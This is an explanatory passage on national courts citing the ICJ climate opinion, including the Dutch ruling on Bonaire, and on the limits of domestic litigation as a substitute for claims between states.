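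National courts have already used the International Court of Justice's (ICJ) climate opinion. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that judges cited the ICJ's conclusions in ruling that the Dutch government had not done enough to protect the inhabitants of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. Unlike the ICJ, Dutch judges can count on their government to carry out most of their orders. According to the International Bar Association's *UN General Assembly adopting landmark ICJ opinion expected to drive greater action*, the General Assembly's resolution adopting the opinion is expected to be a reference point for future climate cases.

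National litigation has two limits as a substitute for claims between states. It depends on independent courts, which several of the states that matter most for AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons lack. It also mainly helps people whom the state already has a duty to protect. The islanders of Bonaire could hold the Netherlands to account because they live under Dutch authority, but the people of Vanuatu, who also face rising seas, probably could not.
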